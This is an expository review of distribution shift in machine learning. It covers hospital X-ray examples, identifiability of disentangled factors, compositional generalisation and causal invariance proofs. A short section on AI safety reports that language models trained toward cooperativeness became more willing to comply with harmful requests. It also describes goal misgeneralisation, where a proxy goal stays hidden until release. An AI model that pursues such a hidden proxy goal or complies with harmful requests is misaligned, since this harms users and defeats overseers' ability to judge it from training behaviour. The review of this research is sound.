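# Structured representations, causal learning and continual learning as ways to keep models accurate when data change

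## How data change, and three proposed remedies

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to examples. Given an input X, such as a chest X-ray, it predicts a target Y, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The classical theory of why this works assumes that the training examples and the later cases come from the same probability distribution, but often they do not. Researchers call the difference *distribution shift* and write it P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y). It usually reduces accuracy, and the loss can be severe. *Towards Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) cites numerous studies in which models under heavy shift did badly, often worse than random guessing.

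Researchers have proposed three broad remedies. A model could learn the hidden structure that generates the data, learn which relations are causal, or keep learning after its release.

### A diagnostic model changes hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital. They measured its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Its AUC was 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 on patients from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. On a third set of patients, from Indiana, it was 0.756, but that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out chance as the cause of the drop.

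The hospitals differed in several ways, including their patients' average age, which was 63 at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH. If only the mix of images, P(X), differs, and the probability of a diagnosis given an image, P(Y|X), stays the same, the change is called *covariate shift*. A model can still lose accuracy because it fitted the old hospital's common images most closely, and the new hospital may have many images of a kind that was rare at the old one. The standard correction weights each training example by p_new(x)/p_old(x), so that the weighted training data matches the new mix. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) points out that this makes sense only if the training data covers every kind of image the new hospital produces.

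Pneumonia was also far more common at Mount Sinai: 34.2% of X-rays against 1.2% at the NIH. Under *label shift*, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y), how sick and healthy lungs look, stays the same. Suppose that a certain shadow is five times as likely in a patient with pneumonia as in one without. By Bayes' rule, a patient with that shadow has pneumonia with probability 72% at Mount Sinai and about 6% at the NIH. So label shift changes P(Y|X) too, but the new prevalence is the only new number needed to correct for it. Label shift cannot explain the fall in AUC from 0.802 to 0.717, because AUC compares sick patients with healthy ones and does not depend on how many there are of each, so something else must have differed as well.

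One possible cause is a difference in labelling. A rule-based program had labelled the NIH's X-rays for pneumonia using their radiology reports; for Mount Sinai, Zech and colleagues trained a different program on 405 reports that people had labelled by hand. If two hospitals would label the same image differently, P(Y|X) changes in a way that prevalence figures don't capture, which is called *concept shift*. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution to it without assumptions about how the labelling changed, and someone may have to relabel part of the data. Liu and colleagues apply the term to any change in P(Y|X), while *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) limits it to cases in which P(X) does not change.

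Training on more hospitals does not automatically help. When Zech and colleagues pooled X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH, the AUC on new patients from both hospitals rose to 0.931, but the same model scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone, 0.733 on the NIH patients alone and 0.815 in Indiana. Much of the apparent gain probably came from distinguishing the two hospitals. A network could identify the source hospital for more than 99.9% of their X-rays, and ranking patients by their hospital's pneumonia rate alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Hospital identity was a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicted the target in training through a relation that can weaken or reverse elsewhere.

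Data can also change within a single hospital. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four unaltered clinical prediction systems for 18 to 24 months. One used CT and MR scans to estimate the risk of a bad outcome within 30 days; its AUC was 0.86 before release and 0.79 from the seventh month on. Another, which warned of deterioration on the wards, ranked patients almost as well in its first six months as before release (AUC 0.81 against 0.82), but its predicted probabilities already matched outcomes less closely. This drift was more closely associated with missing and late data entries than with changes in patient demographics. The loss of accuracy can also be small. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* reports that, in predicting deaths among 2018 patients in Hong Kong's intensive care units, a model trained on 2008 admissions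 had an AUC of 0.852, against 0.878 for one trained on 2017 admissions.

### Ordinary training and three settings

A *domain* is one source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a region or a year. *Ordinary training* pools the examples from all training domains and searches for the model f with the smallest average error on them,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n is the number of examples and ℓ measures how wrong a single prediction is. The technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. It exploits any correlation that lowers the average, hospital identity included, and it is the baseline that every remedy has to beat. *In-domain accuracy* is accuracy on fresh data from the training domains, and *out-of-domain accuracy* is accuracy on a domain that training left out. For the pooled pneumonia model, with AUC as the measure, these were 0.931 and 0.815.

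How much a learner can do about the gap depends on what data it receives from the target domain, where people will use it. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) sorts learning problems by what data the learner receives, and three of its settings matter most for shift.

| Setting | Data from the target domain | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | None | The model learns from several hospitals and goes to a new one as it is |
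| Domain adaptation | A sample, often without labels | The new hospital supplies a batch of X-rays before use begins |
| Continual learning | A stream, with labels as they come in | The model keeps updating over months and years of use |

A domain adaptation method uses data from the target domain during training, unlike a domain generalisation method, so a direct comparison of their scores is weak evidence of which idea is better.

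### What each remedy promises

One proposed remedy is to learn structured representations, which separate the factors that produce an observation. An X-ray, for example, depends on anatomy, disease, posture and scanner settings. A model that represented each of these separately could handle pneumonia on a scanner where it had never seen the disease, as a new combination of two things it already knew. *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2017) demonstrates a simple version of this idea. It applied several transformations to images of handwritten digits and trained separate modules to undo them, without telling the modules which transformation each image had undergone. Such modules should be reusable wherever the same transformations occur.

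Causal learning looks for relations that hold while other things change. Its basic unit is the *mechanism*, the process that produces a variable from its direct causes. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) treats any real-world distribution as a product of mechanisms,

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | direct causes of Xᵢ),

so that every shift comes from a change in at least one of them. The paper adds the hypothesis that small shifts usually touch only a few. A new scanner changes how lungs turn into images; it does not change how bacteria inflame lungs. A predictor that relies only on unchanged mechanisms should keep working. Which relation is the mechanism depends on the direction of causation. Pneumonia causes the shadow on the X-ray, so for a laboratory-confirmed diagnosis the mechanism is P(X|Y). If the target is a radiologist's verdict on the image, the image causes the label and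 the mechanism is P(Y|X).

Continual learning updates the model as the data change, whatever the cause, so it doesn't require a theory of what will change. The update can be small. For example, *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information* suggests evaluating a simple correction to the overall level of predicted risk when an outcome becomes more or less common. The update can also be as large as retraining the whole model, but new training may then erase old knowledge, or the model may gradually lose its ability to learn.

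Structured representations and causal learning prepare a model before the data change, so they could in principle help with the first patient at a new hospital. Continual learning updates the model after the change, so some patients receive less accurate predictions before it adapts. Developers can combine these approaches.

### Why no method can handle every shift

No method works without some assumption about how new data relate to old, as a counting argument shows. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example. An unknown function f maps the whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and the training data are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The other 16 inputs are free, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, and each possible value of f(0) occurs in exactly 19¹⁵ of them. Most people would guess that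 f(0) = 0, which follows from the rule f(x) = x. The rule f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11), with arithmetic modulo 19, fits the same three observations and gives f(0) = 9. Preferring the first rule therefore requires an assumption that does not come from these data.

Experience with earlier problems does not remove the difficulty. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each whole problem as a single data point and repeat the count. If every sequence of problems is possible, the past ones leave the next one completely open. For continual learning, this means that a long record of past changes does not by itself determine the next change. The theorem shows that successful generalisation depends on an assumption the data alone cannot justify. It does not show that generalisation fails in practice, because it counts all functions equally, and some are evidently more likely than others in the world.

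Unlabeled inputs from the target domain can be of little use to a learner. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) collects impossibility results for this setting. Even when covariate shift holds exactly and a single classifier does well in both domains, the inputs of the two domains may have too little in common for the learner to succeed. Its error can then exceed one half, worse than tossing a coin, with probability greater than one half. The same failure can occur when the inputs look alike to the learner but no classifier available to it does well in both domains.

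*Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (Arjovsky, 2021) concludes that the researcher's job is to find good assumptions, and gives two tests for judging them. First, real problems should satisfy the assumption at least approximately, which rules out assumptions that are too strong. Second, some algorithm should be able to gain accuracy even when the assumption holds only approximately, which rules out assumptions that are too weak.

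Each remedy therefore assumes that something stays the same. Learning structure assumes that new data consist of old parts, which fails for a disease absent from the training data. Causal learning assumes that the mechanism the predictor relies on stays the same, but a new official definition of pneumonia would change it. Continual learning assumes that the near future resembles the recent past and that feedback arrives while it is still relevant. In the four systems that Kopanitsa followed, the true outcome took from a day to eight weeks to become known.

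### The link to AI safety

Shift concerns safety researchers because developers train and test AI systems in some situations and release them into others, where the systems' behavior may change as well as their accuracy. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, strengthened one trait at a time in three language models and measured the effect on 23 other traits. Training on examples of cooperative answers also made the models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Such side effects were hard to predict. Forecasts by the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 had a rank correlation of at most about 0.35 with the results, while forecasts based on running the same training on other models reached 0.71.

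A system may also learn the wrong goal without showing any sign of it during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the dangerous kind of shift, in which a proxy goal and the true goal lead to the same behaviour in nearly all training situations but to different behaviour in most situations after release. Good behaviour in training then gives almost no evidence about which goal the system learned.

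*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a shift in the data distribution does not prove that a model fails, and that no general rule relates the size of a shift to the size of the risk. A change confined to rare but consequential cases can matter even when average performance stays the same.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

A proof covers every dataset that satisfies its assumptions, including those nobody has collected yet, but it does not show whether any actual hospital's data satisfy them.

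In a controlled experiment, researchers create the shift themselves, so they know its cause. Zech and colleagues drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping the overall rate of pneumonia the same but varying how the cases were split between the hospitals. When one hospital's rate was roughly ten times the other's, scores rose on new patients from the same two hospitals but not on patients from Indiana. This isolates unequal prevalence as a cause, which the original comparison could not do. The weakness is that the experimenters choose the kind and size of the shift, and may choose one that suits the method they are testing.

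Tests on natural differences between places use shifts of realistic size and mixture. But age, equipment, labelling and prevalence all change together, so these tests rarely show why a method succeeded or failed. They also tend to cover few domains, and a result from three hospital systems is weak evidence about a fourth.

Records kept over time capture details that other kinds of evidence mostly omit, such as the order of changes and the delay before labels become available. But each record is a single history that nobody can rerun, so Kopanitsa presents the link between missing data and decline as an association, not a cause. A record of a model that was never updated can show that the model got worse. To find out whether updating would have prevented this, researchers have to replay the same data, in order, to a model that learns as it goes.

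## Proofs that hidden structure can be learned and recombined

Structured representations can help with changed data only if the model recovers the hidden parts that make up its data and handles those parts correctly in combinations that were absent from training. A model may recover the parts and still mishandle new combinations of them.

The proofs start from a simple model of where data come from:

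x = g(z), with z = (z₁, …, z_d).

Here x is an observation such as an image, z lists the hidden *factors of variation*, such as shape, position and lighting, and the generator g turns z into x. The learner is given only x. It usually trains an *encoder*, which maps an image to a short list of numbers, and a *decoder*, which maps the numbers back to an image. The encoding is *disentangled* if each factor has its own part of the list of numbers. The factors are *identifiable* if the available data determine them up to harmless changes, such as listing position before shape or measuring position in inches.

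### Two ways to look for the factors

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) compresses images and rebuilds them. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every coordinate of the code. The algorithm draws a random value for each coordinate from the Gaussian with that mean and variance, and the decoder rebuilds the image from these values. Training adjusts both networks to minimise

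reconstruction error + β · KL(encoder's distribution ‖ prior).

The KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution lies from a fixed *prior*, in which all coordinates are independent and usually standard Gaussian. An ordinary VAE sets β to 1, and a beta-VAE usually sets it higher. Every coordinate that carries information about the image adds to the loss. Researchers hope that the code with the smallest KL term that still describes the image adequately will give each independent source of variation its own coordinate.

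*Slot attention* is a method for separating an image into objects. A network first turns the image into feature vectors, one for each small region. The algorithm creates a few vectors called slots, with random starting values, and scores how well each slot matches each region. It scales the scores so that each region's weights sum to one across the slots, so a larger weight for one slot leaves less for the others. It then updates each slot using the weighted average of the region features. After a few rounds, the regions of one object tend to belong to the same slot. A decoder turns each slot into a picture and a mask, and the masks set how much each picture contributes to each pixel. Training minimises reconstruction error without object labels.

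In *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations*, Dang-Nhu (2021) asks that a representation not only give each object its own slot but also store the object's properties in separate coordinates, with the same layout in every slot. Dang-Nhu trained three slot-based models with and without a penalty on their codes. Removing the penalty lowered disentanglement but tended to improve the division of pixels among objects, so that division probably comes from the architecture rather than the penalty.

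### Why unlabelled images cannot settle the encoding

An impossibility theorem limits all such methods. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that, for any set of two or more independent factors, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the distribution of the factors unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old factor.

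Two Gaussian factors show why. Let z₁ be an object's brightness and z₂ its size, independent of each other, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2). It depends only on the distance from the origin, so a rotation does not change it. Rotating by 45° (and flipping one axis, which makes no difference) gives

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

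Both new coordinates have variance 1. Their covariance is (Var z₁ − Var z₂)/2 = 0, so they are independent, because they are jointly Gaussian. A second generator that undoes the rotation and then applies g produces exactly the same images from u, with the same frequencies. But a change in brightness alone now changes both coordinates. No number of images is enough to distinguish the two explanations, and every rotation angle that is not a multiple of 90° gives another one. Requiring the coordinates to be independent does not help, because u₁ and u₂ are also independent.

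Gaussians are merely the easiest case. For uniform factors, one can stretch each factor into a Gaussian, rotate, and squeeze the result back.

The theorem does not rule out that a method's built-in preferences happen to suit real images. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models: six VAE-based methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven image datasets with known factors. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores on average. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Some runs produced well-disentangled codes, but neither reconstruction error nor the other label-free measures reliably identified them. Reusing the settings that had scored best on one dataset helped only a little. On a randomly chosen dataset, the resulting model matched or beat a randomly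 selected one in 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% if the disentanglement measure also changed. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), the journal version, adds that what counts as disentangled can depend on the measure.

The study also tested the claim that a classifier built on a disentangled code needs fewer labelled examples. It compared accuracy after 100 examples with accuracy after 10,000 and found no reliable advantage for codes with higher disentanglement scores. This is only weak evidence against disentanglement itself, because the methods did not reliably achieve it.

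### What makes the factors identifiable

Researchers get around the theorem by restricting either the distribution of the factors or the generator (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023, *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*). The Gaussian example shows how several kinds of extra information help.

One kind is an *auxiliary variable*, something recorded alongside each image. Suppose it is the hospital, and at one hospital brightness has variance 4 while size has variance 1. The covariance of u₁ and u₂ there is (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so the rotated coordinates are no longer independent within that hospital, and the learner can reject them. Rejecting every nonlinear mixture takes more hospitals. A theorem by Hyvärinen and colleagues, which Lachapelle and colleagues restate, requires 2d + 1 values of the auxiliary variable with sufficiently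 different effects on the d factors, so ten factors would require 21 hospitals.

Paired observations let the learner prefer codes in which few coordinates change. If two photographs of the same object differ only in brightness, the correct code changes in one coordinate and the rotated code in two. An intervention gives a similar clue at the level of whole datasets. If a technician changes the exposure setting, and no other factor depends on it, the distribution of only one coordinate of the correct code should change. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) gives conditions under which images paired with text, such as captions, identify individual concepts in a hierarchy. Each kind of information can fail in its own way. Pairs, for example, may not help if nearly everything differs between the two observations, as it may in X-rays of one patient taken a year apart.

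Restricting the generator needs no extra data. Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, studied scenes in which each pixel depends on at most one object at a time. They proved that an invertible model with the same property recovers the objects, even if the objects depend on one another, as cups and saucers do. Lachapelle and colleagues allow objects to share pixels as long as their contributions add up:

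g(z) = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …,

where each zₖ may now be a whole block of factors, such as the two coordinates of a ball. If the learned decoder is also such a sum and reconstructs the training images perfectly, it recovers the blocks, though not necessarily the separate factors inside them.

That theorem requires the generator to be sufficiently nonlinear. A linear generator, g(z) = Az, fails because for any invertible matrix V, the generator AV with factors V⁻¹z gives the same images and is also a sum. The factor values seen in training must also form one connected region, since otherwise the objects assigned to two slots could be swapped from one region to the next. The factors may be strongly dependent, however, which is more realistic than the independence that a beta-VAE assumes.

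### From 19 combinations to 100

Most of these conditions concern data like the training data. In *Interaction Asymmetry*, Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024) point out that assumptions about the distribution of the factors cannot guarantee *compositional generalisation*, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. Two generators can agree on every combination in the training data and differ on all the others. Only a restriction on the generator itself can ensure that its outputs for the training combinations determine its outputs for new ones.

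Addition is such a restriction, and a small example shows its strength. Suppose that x = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) and that each factor has 10 possible values, which gives 100 combinations. Write x(i, j) for the image with value i of the first factor and value j of the second. Pick a reference value a for the first factor and b for the second, and observe only the images that contain at least one of them. In a 10-by-10 grid these form one row and one column, or 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 images. Every other image follows from

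x(i, j) = x(i, b) + x(a, j) − x(a, b).

To check this, write out the right-hand side:

f₁(i) + f₂(b) + f₁(a) + f₂(j) − f₁(a) − f₂(b) = f₁(i) + f₂(j).

If a pixel has brightness 2 in the reference image, 5 after changing the first factor and 4 after changing the second, it must have brightness 7 after changing both. The 19 images therefore determine the other 81. With a third factor of 10 values, 28 images out of 1,000 are enough.

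At least 19 are needed, because there are 20 unknown component images and only one is redundant. It is redundant because adding a constant image to f₁ and subtracting it from f₂ leaves the visible images unchanged. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) proves the corresponding fact for embeddings, the vectors that vision models use to represent images. If each embedding is the sum of one vector for each concept's value, those vectors are unique up to such shifts, and fully unique once each concept's vectors average to zero.

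Seeing every value of every factor is not enough. The ten diagonal images x(1, 1), …, x(10, 10) include all the values but leave the other 90 images undetermined. But with continuous factors, a band around the diagonal can be enough. Inside the band, the learner can observe how the image changes with z₁ while z₂ stays fixed. When f₁ and f₂ are added, this rate of change is the slope of f₁ and does not depend on z₂. Adding up the slopes along the band recovers f₁ and f₂, apart from constants.

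*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) turned this reasoning into a theorem for a wider range of combining rules. Its learner has an easier task, because it is given the true factors with every training image and the rule that combines the parts. If the training images cover every value of each part and show enough of each part, and the model fits them perfectly, then under mild technical conditions the model is also right on all new combinations. If the model makes even small errors in training, there is no bound yet on how large its errors on new combinations can be.

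They checked the theorem on images of two shapes. In training, at least one of the shapes always stayed close to a standard configuration. A network built from two components and the combining rule explained 95.7% of the variation in new images like those in training and 95.1% across all combinations. A single network with a similar number of parameters explained 94.8% on images like those in training, but across all combinations it did worse than predicting the average image every time. Leaving a gap in the training positions caused errors exactly in that gap.

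Lachapelle and colleagues proved that, under their conditions, an additive decoder trained only to reconstruct images, without being given the true factors, also renders every new combination of the factor values in its training data. In their experiment, two balls moved up and down but were never both in the upper half of the image during training. The additive decoder could still generate images with both balls high, but a non-additive one could not. The theorem does not exclude combinations that may be impossible in reality, such as two solid objects in the same place.

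### Where addition breaks down

Occlusion is an obvious case where the formula fails. Suppose changing the first factor moves a front object with brightness 5 over a black pixel, and changing the second moves a rear object with brightness 3 there. When both objects move, the formula gives 5 + 3 − 0 = 8, but the actual brightness is 5 because the front object hides the rear one. The second factor's contribution now depends on the first, and an additive formula can't represent that dependence.

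The usual slot decoders handle overlap with masks that must sum to one at each pixel. This makes each slot's contribution depend on the others, so the decoder is not additive. The theorems for additive decoders do not cover slot attention as people normally use it.

A model that knows the occlusion rule can still generalise if every part of the rear object is visible in some training image, which is the condition Wiedemer and colleagues set. When they narrowed the diagonal band until parts of the rear object were always hidden, the explained variation over all combinations fell to 58.9%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a version with transparent pixels violated it and still reached 97.9%.

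*Interaction Asymmetry*, a later paper by Brady and colleagues, weakens additivity by grading how strongly parts may interact. Two parts have no interaction if they affect different pixels. They have at most a first-order interaction if they can affect the same pixels but their effects add, so that ∂²g/∂z₁∂z₂ = 0. In a second-order interaction, one part may change the effect of the other, but all third derivatives that involve both parts are zero. The paper assumes that pieces of the same concept interact in more complex ways than pieces of different concepts. For example, the two halves of a car have to move together, but the car can move without the street. Under this assumption and some technical ones, the paper proves disentanglement and compositional generalisation for interactions up to second order.

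The most general result so far allows parts to interact through polynomials, and Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) build on it in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?* In the simplest case,

x = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + c·z₁·z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are single numbers. Writing z₁(i) for the i-th value of the first factor, the row-and-column formula is now wrong by c·(z₁(i) − z₁(a))·(z₂(j) − z₂(b)). If the learner knows the factor values, one image outside the row and column reveals c, and 20 images fix all 100. This covers a wider range of scenes, but the hard edge of one object sliding over another is not a polynomial of low degree. Complete occlusion remains outside every theorem that recovers factors from images alone, because those theorems require an invertible generator and a fully hidden object leaves no trace in the image.

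### The encoder may not keep up

A model's decoder can render new combinations correctly even if its encoder can't recognise them. In the grid example, training determines the encoder's output on only 19 images. A flexible encoder could output anything for the other 81, which are new to it, without changing its training error. Prediction depends on the encoder, since a diagnostic model has to infer the disease from the X-ray.

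Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, proved that additive decoders extrapolate in this setting. To make the encoder extrapolate too, their method encodes two training images, shuffles the slots between them, decodes the mixture into a new image and encodes that image again. A *consistency loss* penalises differences between the shuffled slots and the re-encoded ones. If this loss and the reconstruction error both reach zero, and the generator satisfies the paper's conditions, the encoder and decoder together generalise to all combinations.

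The test used slot attention on images of two shapes that never overlap. On familiar combinations, the slots predicted the shapes' true properties with an R² of 0.99, where 1 is perfect. On new combinations, the R² was 0.81, and making the decoder additive raised it only to 0.83. Most of the improvement came from adding the consistency loss, which trains the encoder on recombinations and raised the R² to 0.92. Removing the random starting values of the slots then brought it to 0.94. In richer scenes, shuffling slots at random could produce nonsensical images, such as one with two backgrounds.

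The 2025 paper by Brady and colleagues shows why it is hard to build the right restriction into the encoder, although doing so would be simpler. A condition such as ∂²g/∂z₁∂z₂ = 0 refers to the factors, and new combinations extend the range of the factors in a known way. The corresponding condition on an encoder applies only along the directions in which real images vary, and nobody knows those directions around unseen combinations. Elsewhere the encoder is almost unconstrained. If the number of pixel values is at least the cube of the number of factors, the encoder's first and second derivatives at a given image can take almost any values. For ten factors, the threshold is 1,000 pixel values, which is fewer than a tiny colour picture has.

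The paper's alternative is to invert the decoder. For a new image, the encoder gives an initial estimate of z, and gradient descent then adjusts z until the decoder's output matches the image. This takes extra computation for every prediction. The encoder can instead be trained in advance on recombined images from the decoder, much as the consistency loss does. In tests on rendered animals, both methods helped with unfamiliar backgrounds, but so did pretraining the encoder on very large image collections. The proof therefore shows that the restriction is hard to build in, but an encoder might still learn it from enough varied data. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (2026) likewise found that encoders without slots match slot-based ones only when they have enough varied data.

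A classifier that reads a code can fail even when the code mixes the factors linearly. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) studies codes y = Wz that have fewer dimensions than there are factors z. Different values of z can then produce the same y, and if their correct answers differ, no linear classifier on y can get both right. Such a classifier may do well in training, where only some combinations of factors occur, and fail on the others. A remedy is again to search, here with sparse coding, which looks for a z with few active factors that explains y. In the paper's example, sparse coding recovered the factors, but a sparse autoencoder, which computes z in a single pass through a trained encoder, did not.

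## Proofs that causal predictors withstand large changes

A model may recover the factors behind its data and still base its predictions on the wrong ones. Causal learning restricts the model to the direct causes of the target, however well other variables predict it in training. This restriction provably gives the smallest worst-case error when the other variables can change without limit, but it often does worse than ordinary training when they change only a little.

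### Structural causal models and interventions

A *structural causal model* gives each variable an assignment, which computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(direct causes of Xᵢ, Uᵢ).

The noise terms U₁, …, Uₙ are independent of one another, and in the usual version no chain of causes leads back to its starting point. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, not the reverse.

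An *intervention* replaces one or more assignments in a structural causal model and leaves the rest unchanged. A hard intervention, written do(X = x), fixes a variable at a value. A soft intervention changes an assignment's function or noise, as when a new scanner changes how X-ray images are produced. The model therefore describes many distributions, one for each possible intervention, while an ordinary statistical model describes only one.

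The claim that one assignment can change while the others stay the same is a substantive assumption, which Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf call the principle of independent causal mechanisms. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, the principle is that changing one mechanism does not change the others, and knowing one gives no information about the others. The paper gives the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The distribution of altitudes, P(A), differs between the countries, but the distribution of temperature at a given altitude, P(T|A), should be nearly the same, because the same physics produces it. The distribution of altitude at a given temperature, P(A|T), need not be similar, because it also depends on how many high stations each country has.

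### Why the direct causes keep their relation to the target

The proof of invariance is very short. Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, credits the result to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who published it in 1943. Let the target's assignment be

Y := f(C, U),

where C stands for all direct causes of Y, and U is noise independent of C. Suppose that an intervention changes anything except f and the distribution of U. Among cases with C = c, the target is f(c, U), and its only source of randomness is U, which behaves as before. So P(Y | C = c) is the same before and after the intervention, even if the value c has become far more common or far rarer.

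Effects of Y lack this protection, because P(Y | effect) generally changes when the process that produces the effect changes or when Y becomes more or less common, as under label shift.

Invariance alone does not make a predictor accurate, since a constant prediction also never changes. The argument for accuracy concerns the worst case. Take Y = X₁ + noise, where the noise has variance 1, and let X₂ be an effect of Y. Consider any linear predictor b₁X₁ + b₂X₂, and let an intervention set X₁ to s and X₂ to t. Setting X₂ has no influence on Y, because X₂ is not one of its causes, so Y is now s + noise. The expected squared error is

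(s − b₁s − b₂t)² + 1.

Unless b₁ = 1 and b₂ = 0, some choice of s and t makes this error arbitrarily large. The causal predictor, which uses X₁ alone, has an error of 1 for every s and t, so it is the only linear predictor whose worst-case error is finite. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) gives the corresponding result for nonlinear functions, again with interventions of any strength on every variable except Y. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) extends the worst-case result to some smaller sets of interventions and to models with hidden variables.

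### How large the change has to be

Real changes are not unlimited, and a complete example shows how much this matters. Let

Y = X₁ + noise and X₂ = aY + noise,

where X₁ and the first noise have variance 1 and the second noise has variance 0.25. For instance, Y could be the severity of an infection, X₁ the patient's exposure and X₂ the brightness of a region in a scan. The number a describes how the scanner turns severity into brightness, and it can differ between hospitals.

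In training, a = 1. Given X₁, the severity Y still has variance 1, while X₂ measures Y with variance 0.25 and so is four times as precise. Least squares therefore gives X₂ four times the weight of X₁ and predicts 0.2·X₁ + 0.8·X₂. Its squared error is 0.2, against 1.0 for X₁ alone. If a then changes, the prediction error is

Y − 0.2·X₁ − 0.8·X₂ = 0.8(1 − a)·X₁ + (1 − 0.8a)·(first noise) − 0.8·(second noise),

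and adding up the variances gives 1.28a² − 2.88a + 1.8.

| Value of a in the new domain | Least squares from a = 1 | X₁ alone | Least squares refitted in the new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −1 | 5.96 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Halving a more than triples the error of least squares, but the error is still well below that of the causal predictor. The causal predictor has the lower error only when a falls below about 0.32, where the effect has lost two thirds of its strength, or rises above about 1.93. At a = −1, where bright regions have become dark, the old least-squares weights give a very large error. X₂ is still just as informative there, and refitting on labelled data would bring the error back to 0.20 by reversing the sign of its weight. The causal predictor ignores X₂ at every value of a, so it avoids the very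 large error but never uses the information in X₂.

Whether the causal predictor does better on average also depends on the size of the changes. If *a* varies between future domains around a mean of 1 with standard deviation *s*, the old least-squares predictor has an average error of 0.2 + 1.28*s*², which exceeds the causal predictor's 1.0 only if *s* is above about 0.79. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove a more general version for predictors trained on several pooled domains. If *a* averages zero across domains, the causal predictor is at least as good on average as one fitted to the pooled data. Otherwise, this is guaranteed only if *a* varies enough between domains. Nastl and Hardt later tested whether causal features help under natural shifts.

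### What the proofs assume

The proof requires the target's own mechanism, f, to stay the same. It no longer applies if, for example, a new treatment changes how exposure leads to infection.

The model must also include every direct cause that matters. Suppose that Y = X₁ + W + noise, and nobody records W. At the old hospital, W tends to rise by 0.5 when X₁ rises by 1, so a regression on X₁ gives a slope of 1.5. At a new hospital where W and X₁ are unrelated, the right slope is 1. An unrecorded cause does no harm if it is independent of the recorded ones and its distribution never changes, because it then acts like noise.

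Hidden confounding, in which an unrecorded variable influences both a cause and the target, also prevents ordinary regression on the direct causes from finding the true causal function. That function can still be the best choice under unlimited interventions on the inputs, because setting an input by force cuts its link to the confounder.

Even without confounding, a nonlinear function learned from exposures between 0 and 10 may be wrong at 50. The proofs avoid this problem by using linear models, which assume that the same straight line holds at every value. Using a causal predictor also requires knowing which variables are the causes. Data on two variables from one domain cannot determine the direction of causation without further assumptions, although comparing several domains can sometimes reveal invariant relations.

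Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that invariance can be tested in the training domains but not in the future domain, where it has to be assumed.

### Keeping the effects that have not changed

A strictly causal predictor uses only the causes of its target, so it can discard useful information. For example, an X-ray shows the effects of pneumonia, so such a predictor of laboratory-confirmed pneumonia would ignore the image and rely on age and exposure.

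A less restrictive rule allows any set of inputs S for which P(Y | X_S) stays the same across domains. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call this an invariant set, and others call it stable. The direct causes form such a set if Y's mechanism never changes, but a larger set may also qualify. If the example also includes a blood test, X₃ = Y + noise with variance 0.25, which every hospital performs in the same way, then the predictor 0.2·X₁ + 0.8·X₃ has an error of 0.2 for every value of a. This is one fifth of the error from using X₁ alone, and the predictor is just as stable. If the blood test also depends on a variable that changes, such as the time the sample spends in transit, the predictor must include that variable as an input too.

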